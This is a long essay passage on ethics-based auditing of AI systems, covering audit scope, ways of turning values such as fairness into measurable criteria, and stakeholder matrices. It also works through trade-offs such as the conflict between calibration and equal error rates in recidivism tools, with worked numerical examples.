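AstraZeneca's auditors could at least ask what each system was for. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, has no single purpose. It learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its provider releases it, and other firms adapt it to screen résumés, answer patients' questions or write code. The provider cannot foresee all these uses, yet whether an output does harm depends largely on how the model is being used. For example, a slur would be unacceptable in a message to a customer but necessary in material for training content moderators.

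Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, therefore propose auditing in three layers.

| Layer | What auditors examine | When | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Before others adapt the model | Intended and forbidden uses |
| Model | Performance, robustness, leakage of training data, truthfulness | After initial training, before release | Known limitations |
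| Application | The purpose and effects of one product | Before launch and continuously afterwards | Records of what happened in use |

The last column matters most, because each layer's findings are supposed to inform the audits of the other layers. Suppose model auditors find that a model summarises French résumés poorly. Auditors of a recruitment product built on that model would check whether the product handles French applicants and what its maker has done about the problem. If the product's records later show the same fault in Spanish, that information should go back to the model's provider, and governance auditors would check that the provider has a way of acting on it.

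Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors should examine models as well as the applications where harm happens, because some faults start before an application is built. A firm that rents access to a model cannot repair its training data, and a provider should take precautions against risks it can reasonably foresee.

The model layer is the newest and weakest part of the proposal. The authors suggest testing only characteristics that matter ethically, carry over predictably into applications, and can be measured, but few characteristics meet all three criteria. TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but the authors concede that a model could do well on it and still be unreliable in a specialised field. They leave unjust discrimination largely to application audits because what counts as unjust varies with context and the law.

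The proposal does not cover job losses caused by automation, which the authors consider a matter for politics. It also does not require governance audits of firms that build on a model, because there are too many of them. AstraZeneca's experience suggests that the second omission matters, since much there depended on how well each business area managed the systems it used.

Later work has mostly widened the scope. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) applies the three layers to generative AI more broadly. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that, under the EU's non-binding code for general-purpose models, providers of high-risk models should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that a company's own auditors cover models, systems and governance together, and keep doing so as the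 systems change.

Brundage and colleagues take the widest view, making the whole company the main object of the audit. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. Auditors might approve the best-known product while a riskier internal version runs with wider permissions. They might also find each component safe when the combination is not, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat still contributes to harm as one step in a long automated task. But the framework addresses a narrower set of questions, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It has no separate category for discrimination, and it leaves out slow changes such as people losing skills they no longer practise. An ethics audit could use the same company-wide approach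 but would need to add questions.

### Whether to audit the theory behind a tool

An audit's scope can cover a whole system and still leave out whether its task makes sense. Sloane and colleagues object to this in audits of hiring tools, such as software that judges from a video interview whether a candidate is trustworthy. Auditors could balance the software's training data and equalise its results for men and women, but it would still rest on what the authors regard as pseudo-science about links between biology and character. They argue that such software is broken even if it works "as intended", because the intention was unsound.

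A program that scored applicants at random would, over enough applicants, select men and women at the same rate, so it could pass a bias audit while being useless to employers and insulting to applicants. When Sloane and colleagues wrote, New York City was considering a bill that would require yearly bias audits of hiring tools without specifying what the audits should involve. They feared that weak audits would become "a bureaucratic shield for unscrupulous companies".

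Their remedy is to record seven things about a tool: its name, the stage of hiring where employers use it, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumption that makes it seem useful, and the intellectual history of that assumption. They say the usual audits may cover the goal, the data and how the tool works, but generally miss the stage, the assumption and its history.

The history is the least convincing item. Sloane and colleagues trace Humantic AI to physiognomy, the idea that appearance reveals character, although the data they list for it are résumés and online profiles. Disreputable origins also do not show that a test fails. The assumption is more useful to examine, because researchers can check whether personality scores predict job performance. Rhea and colleagues cite a 1965 review that found little evidence that the scores do, and later reviews that agreed. Since the 1990s, some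 psychologists have accepted the "Big Five" model of personality for use in hiring, while others still find its predictions disappointingly weak.

The argument for a narrow scope is that nobody can dismiss the findings as a difference of opinion. Rhea and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether personality is measurable or predicts success. They tested only assumptions that the vendors' own products rely on, such as that a score should not depend on the file format. They took the pass mark from existing literature, spent about $3,000 on subscriptions, and published their software, so a vendor who disputes the result can repeat the test. Sloane also co-wrote this audit, and her earlier paper had recommended stability tests of this kind, so the two camps are compatible.

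The narrow approach, which checks only whether scores are stable, is much better for rejecting a tool than for approving one. A test that gives the same person different scores for irrelevant reasons cannot be measuring personality well, so an auditor can reject it without settling any questions about psychology. Stable scores are much weaker evidence that a test works. For example, a program that scored candidates by the number of letters in their surname would give the same result for a PDF, a Word file and a LinkedIn page, and again a year later, but it would not be measuring personality.

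Auditors who want to recommend a tool have to examine the theory behind it or rely on someone who has. If they lack the time or expertise, they can at least state in the scope that they assumed the theory was sound. For a personality test that gives stable results, they might write, "We assumed, and did not test, that these traits predict performance in this job." An employer would then know to ask the vendor for evidence that they do.

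## The ethical standard an audit applies

Once auditors have settled the scope, they need a standard to judge by. An ethical standard usually starts as a single word, such as "fairness" or "privacy", which nobody can check against a company's records. Turning the word into something checkable takes several steps, and each requires a moral choice.

### From value to measure

The steps run from general to specific. The first is a value, something that people have reason to care about. A principle states in general terms what respecting the value involves, and a requirement applies the principle to a particular kind of system. Auditors then make the requirement more precise by turning it into a criterion. A measure is the evidence and calculation they use to judge whether the auditee meets the criterion. The table shows each step for fairness in an invented hiring tool.

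| Step | Example | Moral choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Whether fairness matters here, and how much compared with speed or cost |
| Principle | Applicants should have equal opportunities | What fairness means |
| Requirement | Age should not affect a qualified applicant's chance of an interview | Which groups to protect |
| Criterion | The tool shortlists qualified applicants over 50 at 90% or more of the rate for younger ones | How large a gap to tolerate |
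| Measure | Shortlisting rates over six months, with two recruiters deciding who was qualified | Whose judgement to trust |

Suppose the recruiters judge 100 older and 200 younger applicants qualified, and the tool shortlisted 66 of the older ones and 160 of the younger ones. The rates are 66% and 80%, so the older applicants' rate is 82.5% of the younger ones'. The tool fails, but it would have passed if the auditors had set the mark at 80%, and they could not determine which mark is right by collecting more data. The result also depends on who the recruiters are. Two others might have judged 30 more of the older applicants qualified. If the tool had shortlisted only 6 of those 30, the ratio would fall to about 69%, and the tool would fail at either mark.

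The choice of principle has the widest effects. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki's research review *Ethics-based AI auditing* (2024) points out that fairness in the EU guidelines has a substantive side (freedom from bias, equal opportunity) and a procedural side (being able to contest a decision and seek redress). The table covers only the substantive side, so an auditor who relied on it would not find out whether rejected applicants can appeal.

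Privacy is just as open to interpretation. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three conceptions of it and what each would mean for a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, users must be able to decide who sees what, and to change their minds. If privacy means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, the designers have to build in rules that let a doctor, but not an employer, see medical data. An app that uploads a patient's whole medical history with her informed consent would respect her privacy if privacy is control, but violate it if privacy is secrecy.

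Nobody can deduce a norm from a value, or a design requirement from a norm, as IoF2020's guide for designers, *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, shows. Its example starts with users' autonomy, moves to the norm that designers should not steer users' decisions, and ends with requirements such as showing the pros and cons of each option. That is a reasonable reading of autonomy, but a farmer who has to read a long list of pros and cons before switching on a pump might not feel freer.

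Ethical standards differ in how precisely they turn principles into measures. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, breaks principles down into "observables", such as whether a system detected a specific vehicle. AstraZeneca's compliance document is not specific enough. It expands the principle "fair" into a promise to treat people "fairly and equitably", which leaves the auditor to decide what fair treatment is.

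*Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides from the California State Assembly, includes a flowchart that explicitly marks the moral choices in an audit. Auditors choose groups and outcomes, measure the outcomes, and look for big differences between the groups. Defining "big" could need its own flowchart, according to a footnote. If the auditors find a big difference, the parties negotiate over whether a valid factor explains it. For example, younger applicants might be more likely to have a forklift licence, which would be a valid explanation only if the job involves driving a forklift. If the parties accept the factor, the auditors allow for it and measure again. If there is no valid factor, the auditors conclude that the system is unfair.

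### Where the standard comes from

Law is the source with the most force. The same slides describe a US government lawsuit against Meta over the unequal display of housing advertisements by race and gender. The settlement set targets, which tighten over time, for the gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. An independent monitor checks whether Meta meets them. Few voluntary standards are as exact. But conduct can be objectionable without being clearly illegal. Mökander gives the example of Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media without users' consent to build a facial recognition system. He thinks it is unclear whether the company broke the law, but evident that it violated people's expectations.

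Published guidelines go further than the law, and they were not written by the organization being audited to suit itself. They largely agree on five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and explicability. Mökander and Floridi warn that this apparent consensus hides political disagreement about what words like "justice" mean.

Professional standards tend to prescribe a procedure for finding values instead of a list of them. Under IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, project teams and stakeholders answer questions drawn from three moral theories (*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, 2022). The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect people's character in the long run if many people used it, and the duty ethics question is which of the team's own maxims the system affects and the team would want society to keep. In three case studies,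 stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Teams treat the values that come up repeatedly as "core", which is a practical way to shorten the list but favours common concerns over serious ones. For example, if only one participant is blind, that person might be the only one to mention screen readers.

An auditor could also start from one moral theory. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, think that principles such as autonomy are too vague to guide developers, and instead propose the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. For example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both lack food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. On this view, an AI tool is ethically problematic if it reduces a central capability, such as health or control over one's surroundings.

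Ratti and Graves anticipate the objection that they have only replaced one vague framework with a more theoretical one. They answer by pointing to "conversion factors", the personal, social and environmental conditions that turn a resource into a real opportunity. A bicycle, for example, is much more useful to someone in the Netherlands than to someone in a desert. An auditor of a diagnostic app would therefore check whether patients can read its advice and reach a clinic, which a list of principles might not have suggested. Conversion factors help auditors decide what to require, but they are less helpful for setting a pass mark. Nussbaum's theory calls for a minimum level of each capability, and Ratti and Graves admit that it is not clear what that level is.

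### Auditing a company against its own principles

A company can also write its own standard, as AstraZeneca did over more than six months of workshops and consultations. The usual worry is that an audit against such a standard shows only that the company follows its own principles. For example, a debt collector could publish the principle "We contact debtors as often as the law allows", use software that calls people at every permitted hour, and be found fully compliant.

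Mökander and Floridi's papers contain a reply to this objection, though they do not name it. Mökander and colleagues argue that it would be naive to wait for moral philosophers to agree before designing and using these systems. An audit obliges a company to state its principles publicly, which exposes them to criticism and makes ethics shopping harder. It also tests whether the company does what it claims. The principles must be "coherent and justifiable", so a company cannot adopt just any list.

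The reply works better against hypocritical firms than against the debt collector. A firm that promises human review of every rejection and provides none will fail its audit. The debt collector has made no such promise, and publishing its principle will change little unless someone with power over the firm objects. The condition that principles be justifiable would rule out the debt collector's principle, but Mökander and colleagues do not say who should apply that condition, and they leave the review of ethical frameworks outside their paper's scope. If auditors apply it, the audit tests more than consistency, which seems an improvement. Auditors could start by comparing the company's list with a published guideline and reporting what is missing. AstraZeneca's principles, for instance, do not mention the environment, although the EU guidelines do.

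A company can also write principles that are hard to break. AstraZeneca, for example, says it will "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", which a team would satisfy by trying, even if its dataset turned out to be poor.

### The relevancy matrix

Other auditors start from harm to people instead of from principles. In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021) define an ethics audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders, meaning anyone its use could affect. Their audit first establishes its purpose and the setting in which people use the algorithm, and then has three parts.

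The auditors first list the stakeholders' interests, dividing a stakeholder group wherever its members face different threats. They then assess 13 features of the algorithm, called metrics, in five categories: bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. They give each feature a written assessment, a number or a grade. Finally, they judge how much a poor result on each feature could threaten each interest. These judgements make up the relevancy matrix.

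The matrix below is an invented example for a hiring tool that automatically rejects low-scoring applicants. The column headings show the tool's grade on each feature, and the cells show how relevant each feature is to each interest.

| Interest | Societal bias: poor | Explainability: poor | Stability: good | Data security: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants: an equal chance of an interview | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
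| Rejected applicants: being able to contest the result | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| All applicants: privacy | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Employer: finding capable staff | Medium | Low | High | Low |

Each cell gets a grade and a relevance rating. Auditors look for poor grades with high relevance, and here they would find two. The tool's bias threatens older applicants' chances, and its lack of explanations leaves rejected applicants with nothing to contest. Stability is highly relevant to the employer, but its grade is good, so it is not a concern. If recruiters read every application and used the score only to decide which to read first, the grades would stay the same, but several of the "high" relevance ratings might drop to "medium". The same software can therefore do well in one audit and badly in another.

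Keeping grades and relevance apart lets separate teams work on each, and lets an auditor reuse the grades when another client buys the same tool. In a blog post also called *The Algorithm Audit*, Brown (2021) adds that separating descriptive features from moral interests forces auditors to think about each stakeholder explicitly.

The separation is imperfect, because potential for abuse is one of the 13 features and nobody can grade it without a view of what counts as abuse. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the direct impacts do not fit neatly into their framework, and that the grades need standard scoring rules that do not yet exist. They count only negative impacts because those are mainly what regulators want to limit. An auditor using the matrix could therefore show that the hiring tool is biased, but not that it is less biased than the recruiters it replaced.

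### The ethical matrix

The ethical matrix gives the people affected a larger role than the relevancy matrix, in which the auditors decide what is relevant to whom. Cathy O'Neil describes it in *Algorithmic Stakeholders* as a grid with stakeholders as rows and their concerns as columns. Ideally, representatives of each group join the discussion and say what it would mean for the algorithm to succeed or fail. Subgroups with their own concerns, such as older or disabled applicants, get their own rows. For each cell, the participants discuss how important the concern is, how likely things are to go wrong, and how bad that would be. The California slides add a final step, in which the auditors design statistical tests and remedies for the most serious risks.

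Brown and colleagues start with a list of features and work out whom each one affects, while users of the ethical matrix hear people's concerns first and then look for ways to test them. People can raise concerns that no standard list includes. For example, an applicant might say that it is degrading to talk to a camera for twenty minutes with no human ever watching. But people cannot report faults they have no way of noticing. Applicants would not have known that their Crystal scores depended on the file format, whereas an auditor working through the 13 features would have tested stability anyway.

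O'Neil admits that the conversations are subjective and that different participants would lead them differently. She offers the matrix as a way to make sure nobody has overlooked an obvious problem. She imagines IBM, Microsoft and Amazon could have used one to discover, before outside researchers did, that their facial recognition worked much worse on women and people of colour. This is plausible, but it depends on the companies inviting the right people and then running the tests.

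### Checklists and open questions

The EU's expert group turned its guidelines into a list of questions for self-assessment, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (2020). Checklists like this are inexpensive, and they give an employee who is worried about a project something official to point to. They also make systems easier to compare, because companies answer the same questions. But companies with very different practices can give the same answers. For example, a company with a staffed appeals office and one with only an email address that nobody reads can both truthfully answer yes to "Can people contest decisions?"

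Some authors want to turn the answers into a rating. The AI Ethics Impact Group, a German-based project, proposed breaking values down into criteria, indicators and observables, then giving each value a grade on a label. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) objects that the group does not explain how it arrived at its six values. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that nobody can benchmark ethics and that it is better to ask which values a system encodes and whose they are. Grades also change behaviour. Mökander and Floridi cite Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

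AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is "fair" or "robust", instead of yes-or-no ones. One of them said the richest information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions". Mökander and Floridi found the audit was most fruitful when staff and auditors argued about how to measure a property. They conclude that metrics in such an audit serve mainly to prompt ethical discussion, not to decide whether a system is ethical. That suits a company that wants to learn, but a regulator or a rejected applicant needs that decision.

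A checklist covers only the problems people foresaw when writing it, and a discussion covers only what the participants think of and dare to say. A checklist can show a gap, though, as the empty accountability row did in the Copenhagen audit. It is probably best to go through the checklist first and then ask for evidence behind the answers, such as the last three complaints and what the company did about them.

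### When reasonable people disagree

If the hiring tool added points for applicants who grew up in poor districts, one person might think this unfair because equal qualifications should count equally. Another might think it unfair to leave the points out, because good grades are harder to get in a bad school. Both could be well informed and well-meaning, and more data on the tool may not settle their disagreement.

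Van de Poel distinguishes disagreements about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, how best to understand it, and what it requires in a particular case. The dispute over the extra points is about how to understand fairness. If the two people agreed on that and disagreed only about which districts count as poor, their dispute would be about what fairness requires in this case, and it would be much easier to settle.

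One response is for auditors to describe a system's values without judging them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) criticises AI benchmarks that embed moral norms while appearing neutral, and proposes comparing the values in a model's answers with those that people report in the World Values Survey. This would show whose views a chatbot reflects but not whether those views are defensible, since, as Van de Poel notes, discrimination does not become valuable because some people value it.

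Auditors who do want to judge can look for public reasons, which people with different moral or religious outlooks could all accept. Van de Poel borrows a related idea from the philosopher John Rawls, the "overlapping consensus", in which people agree on what to do for different reasons. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian might both support giving rejected applicants an explanation, the first because it exposes harmful errors and the second because it treats applicants with respect. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, similarly hope for resolutions that are "at least publicly defensible", even if imperfect. But no such consensus may exist on the extra points, and Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise can simply reflect the views of the most powerful.

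Auditors can also choose a view and state it. Mökander and colleagues hold that which definition of fairness an organisation chooses matters less than whether it openly states and justifies its choice. Auditors might write, "We took fairness to mean equal treatment of equal qualifications." This is honest and easy to do, but it doesn't tell a reader who disagrees what the auditors would have found under another definition.

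A report with several verdicts would show readers whether the result depends on the ethical standard applied. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) describes a similar approach for assistive technologies, such as devices used in care. Researchers simulate a device's behaviour and score it with a "value model", which translates events into a number for each value. They can then change the value model and see how the scores change, mainly to check whether the model is plausible. Auditors could use the same technique to find out which moral disagreements affect the result. A drawback of reporting several verdicts is that an auditee can advertise the one it likes best.

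These approaches work better together. Auditors need public reasons to decide which views to include, since a report should not contain a verdict based on the view that women should not work. If the remaining views lead to the same finding, one verdict with its assumptions stated is enough. If the tool also marked applicants down for past sick leave that had no bearing on the job, both people in the dispute would call that unfair, and the auditors could say so without qualification. On the extra points, the auditors would give two verdicts with equal prominence, and the employer would have to defend its choice.

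## Trade-offs between values, and how auditors analyse them

A system may be unable to fully satisfy every value in an ethical standard, even when people agree on all of them. For example, a hospital may want both accurate diagnoses and private records, but its software becomes more accurate as it receives more records. In an ethical tension like this, a system can only serve one value better by serving another less well.

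### A catalogue of tensions

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, list eight tensions that recur in debates about AI. The table gives an example of each, mostly adapted from theirs.

| Tension | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and fairness | The model that is most accurate on average does badly for a minority |
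| Accuracy and explainability | The most accurate model is too complex for its users to follow |
| Quality of services and privacy | A hospital gives a company patient records in return for better diagnostic software |
| Privacy and transparency | A full account of the training data would expose the people in it |
| Personalisation and solidarity | Insurers forecast each person's needs, and healthy people stop supporting public services |
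| Convenience and dignity | People lose skills that an automated assistant now exercises for them |
| Satisfaction of preferences and equality | Automation creates new industries but deepens poverty and exclusion |
| Efficiency and safety or sustainability | Developers release a product before they have made sure that it is safe |

The conflicts come from particular uses of technology. Efficiency and privacy, for example, conflict in some data-driven services but not everywhere. Whittlestone and colleagues do not claim the list is complete, and suggest looking for further tensions between winners and losers, the short and the long term, and individuals and the wider community. A health app, for instance, might advise each user against a vaccination and seriously harm public health.

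Teams using Z-Inspection, the procedure behind the Copenhagen audit, treat the list as prompts. Vetter and colleagues report that the list helps members with no background in ethics explain why a technical fault is also an ethical problem. The teams then decide what type of conflict they face.

### True dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas

In a true dilemma, two values conflict and no solution can satisfy both. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. They think some definitions of fairness conflict in the same way. Someone has to choose, and Vetter and colleagues advise a system's owners to acknowledge the dilemma openly and give reasons for their choice.

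A dilemma in practice comes from the present limits of knowledge, technology, time or money. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is an example, because researchers are developing ways to make complex models clearer without making them less accurate. The system's owners can accept a trade-off now, postpone using the system while they pay for research, or do some of each. Auditors usually recommend technical work, such as collecting more data or testing the model further.

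A false dilemma has an option that serves both values. Suppose a hospital says it must give a software company its patients' names to get a good diagnostic tool. If the tool works just as well without the names, the auditors can recommend leaving them out.

The boundary between the last two types is blurred, because Whittlestone and colleagues also mention waiting for better technology as a way out of a false dilemma. Z-Inspection teams classify tensions by consensus, although whether a better option exists is largely a factual question. Auditees also have an interest in calling a problem a true dilemma, since nobody can blame them for not solving one. Auditors should probably accept that label only after seeing which alternatives the auditee tried and how well they worked.

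### One conflict in numbers

Suppose a tool flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, and auditors compare its results for two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 300 people reoffend, and in group B, 100 do. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. By these two measures, the tool treats the groups equally.

In group A, the tool correctly flags 240 of the 300 reoffenders. Those 240 make up 80% of its flags, so it must flag 300 people in all, including 60 who do not reoffend. The same reasoning gives 20 false flags in group B.

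| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 80 |
| False flags | 60 | 20 |
| People who do not reoffend | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 60 of 700, or 8.6% | 20 of 900, or 2.2% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is therefore almost four times as likely to receive a false flag as someone like that in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

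FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, so 1 − FNR is its sensitivity. Among N people, the tool makes p × (1 − FNR) × N correct flags. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which is 0.25 in this example. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the formula for FPR. For group A, the result is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 8.6%.

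If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only the first factor can differ. Unequal base rates then lead to unequal false positive rates, unless the tool produces no false positives.

Equalising the false positive rates would mean giving up one of the other equalities. If the tool kept its 80% sensitivity but group B's false positive rate rose to 8.6%, group B would have about 77 false flags, and only 51% of its flags would be correct. If group A's rate fell to 2.2% and 80% of its flags were still correct, the tool would miss about 238 of the group's 300 reoffenders instead of 60.

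Better prediction helps, but how much depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. If sensitivity and PPV both rose to 95%, the false positive rates would fall to 2.1% for group A and 0.6% for group B. The difference would shrink from about six percentage points to less than two, but group A's rate would still be almost four times group B's.

Chouldechova found this pattern in ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the risk tool it had criticised for its false positives. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, and above a certain cutoff a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both. If COMPAS had also caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate under the formula would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high. COMPAS caught a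 larger share of the Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in each group.
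- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if one of these conditions is nearly met. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

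Auditors should state the denominator of each error rate, because experts define the same terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. The disparity in the example would disappear under that definition, because the rate would be 20% for both groups.

### Which equality matters, if any

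The mathematics shows that these equalities conflict, but it doesn't show which of them fairness requires. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The calculations also rely on the recorded base rates. If 30% of both groups reoffended, but the police caught all the reoffenders in group A and only a third of those in group B, the records would still show 30% and 10%.

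Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for comparing error rates. She says that equally reliable flags help us decide what to believe about a person, but fairness mainly concerns how we treat people, which also depends on how harmful mistakes would be. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because wrongly convicting someone is much worse than wrongly making them pay damages.

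Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In the example, the ratio is 0.43 for group A and 0.11 for group B. This difference seems to mean that the tool gives less weight to avoiding false accusations against group A than against group B. Hellman says we should not "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

She acknowledges, however, that this appearance can be misleading. The ratio also depends on who is in each group, so it can differ even if the tool treats people identically when the evidence against them is the same. She regards a difference as a reason to investigate whether the data are wrong, as when arrests reflect where the police patrol, or whether they are accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. For example, if people who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts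 the abuse against them makes them suffer for it twice.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that fairness requires most of these equalities. He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then assigning people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
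|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, including Hellman's ratio, even though the base rates are equal. Its errors differ between the rooms because room B has more borderline cases. The one criterion it satisfies is calibration within groups. Hedden thinks this is probably a requirement of fairness, since without it the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups.

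*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper in which Hertweck and three colleagues reply that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that his coin case is unrealistic, because nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and race affects people's lives in ways that a room does not affect a coin. He still needs only one fair algorithm that violates a criterion to show that fairness does not always require that criterion. This seems right, but it leaves open whether fairness requires the criterion in a courtroom.

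Calibration has critics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu objects that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, notes that ordinary machine learning often produces scores calibrated by group even when it isn't designed to, so some researchers doubt that calibration is much use for detecting bias.

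Fleisher proposes that meeting or violating any of these criteria is at most evidence about fairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what else is known about the system. Hellman also treats unequal error ratios as a warning sign, and Hedden allows that they may be one. Fleisher's proposal suits auditors well. In the example, they would report 8.6% and 2.2%, then check how the police recorded reoffending, which facts about a person raised the score, and whether more accurate predictions were possible.

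The auditors would still need to ask what a flag leads to. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal statistical prospects of benefit and harm. The gap between the groups looks unfair if people are released because they will not reoffend, but it may be acceptable if they are released because the available evidence suggests a low risk. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most fairness measures reflect the interests of the decision-maker, and that researchers should study how decisions affect people's welfare. For example, a false flag that sends someone to jail affects them very differently from one that leads to an unnecessary offer of job training.

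### Choosing a threshold

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off even when there is only one group. In the table, a hypothetical tool gives calibrated scores to 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 reoffend.

| Flag scores of at least | Missed reoffenders | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra reoffender caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 20 | |
| 0.4 | 60 | 110 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 230 | 4 |
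| 0.05 | 0 | 800 | 19 |

The last column shows how many more false alarms there are for each additional reoffender caught. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 catches 30 more reoffenders but causes 120 more false alarms, or four for each reoffender. An official who refuses to lower the threshold is in effect judging that missing a reoffender is less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

The general rule is to flag a person when the expected harm of not flagging them is greater than that of flagging them. If the person's chance of reoffending is p, a missed case does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, then the expected harm is pM without a flag and (1 − p)F with one. These are equal when p = F/(F + M), which is the threshold for flagging. A threshold of 0.5 therefore implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.2 implies that a missed case is four times as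 bad as a false alarm.

People weigh false alarms against missed cases very differently in different settings. Hellman cites the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, it implies that courts should convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. Airport screeners act on much weaker suspicion because a search does little harm and a missed terrorist could kill many people. For tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed case is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies thresholds from 28% down to 6% or lower. Courts might therefore treat someone as dangerous on evidence far too weak to convict them, which may be defensible if the consequences are mild but still needs to be justified.

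The same calculation can reveal a choice that nobody has justified. In the Copenhagen trial, acting on every alert would have meant sending about 28 more ambulances for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. The service could have asked doctors, dispatchers and the public whether that was worthwhile.

A single threshold applies the same exchange rate to both groups, but it will often produce unequal false positive rates when base rates differ. Equalising those rates may require a higher threshold for group A, so that the court needs stronger evidence to flag its members. Hedden mentions separate thresholds as a possible response when the predictions are fair but acting on them has unjust effects. Many people would object that two defendants with the same risk should receive the same treatment.

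Developers should not set the threshold alone. A developer who ships a tool with a default of 0.5 has decided how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, perhaps without noticing. False alarms harm defendants and missed cases harm future victims, while the developer suffers little from either. A cost-benefit analysis can inform the decision, but Whittlestone and colleagues warn that its numbers can hide controversial value judgements. They recommend public deliberation in which everyone affected has a voice and any trade-off respects people's rights. It would be sensible for developers to supply the table and for a publicly answerable body, such as a court authority, to choose the row and publish its reasons. Auditors could then check whether this happened.

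### Description, argument and verdict

An auditor who finds a trade-off can describe it, argue for one way of resolving it, or judge how the auditee resolved it. Each of these tasks needs a different kind of support.

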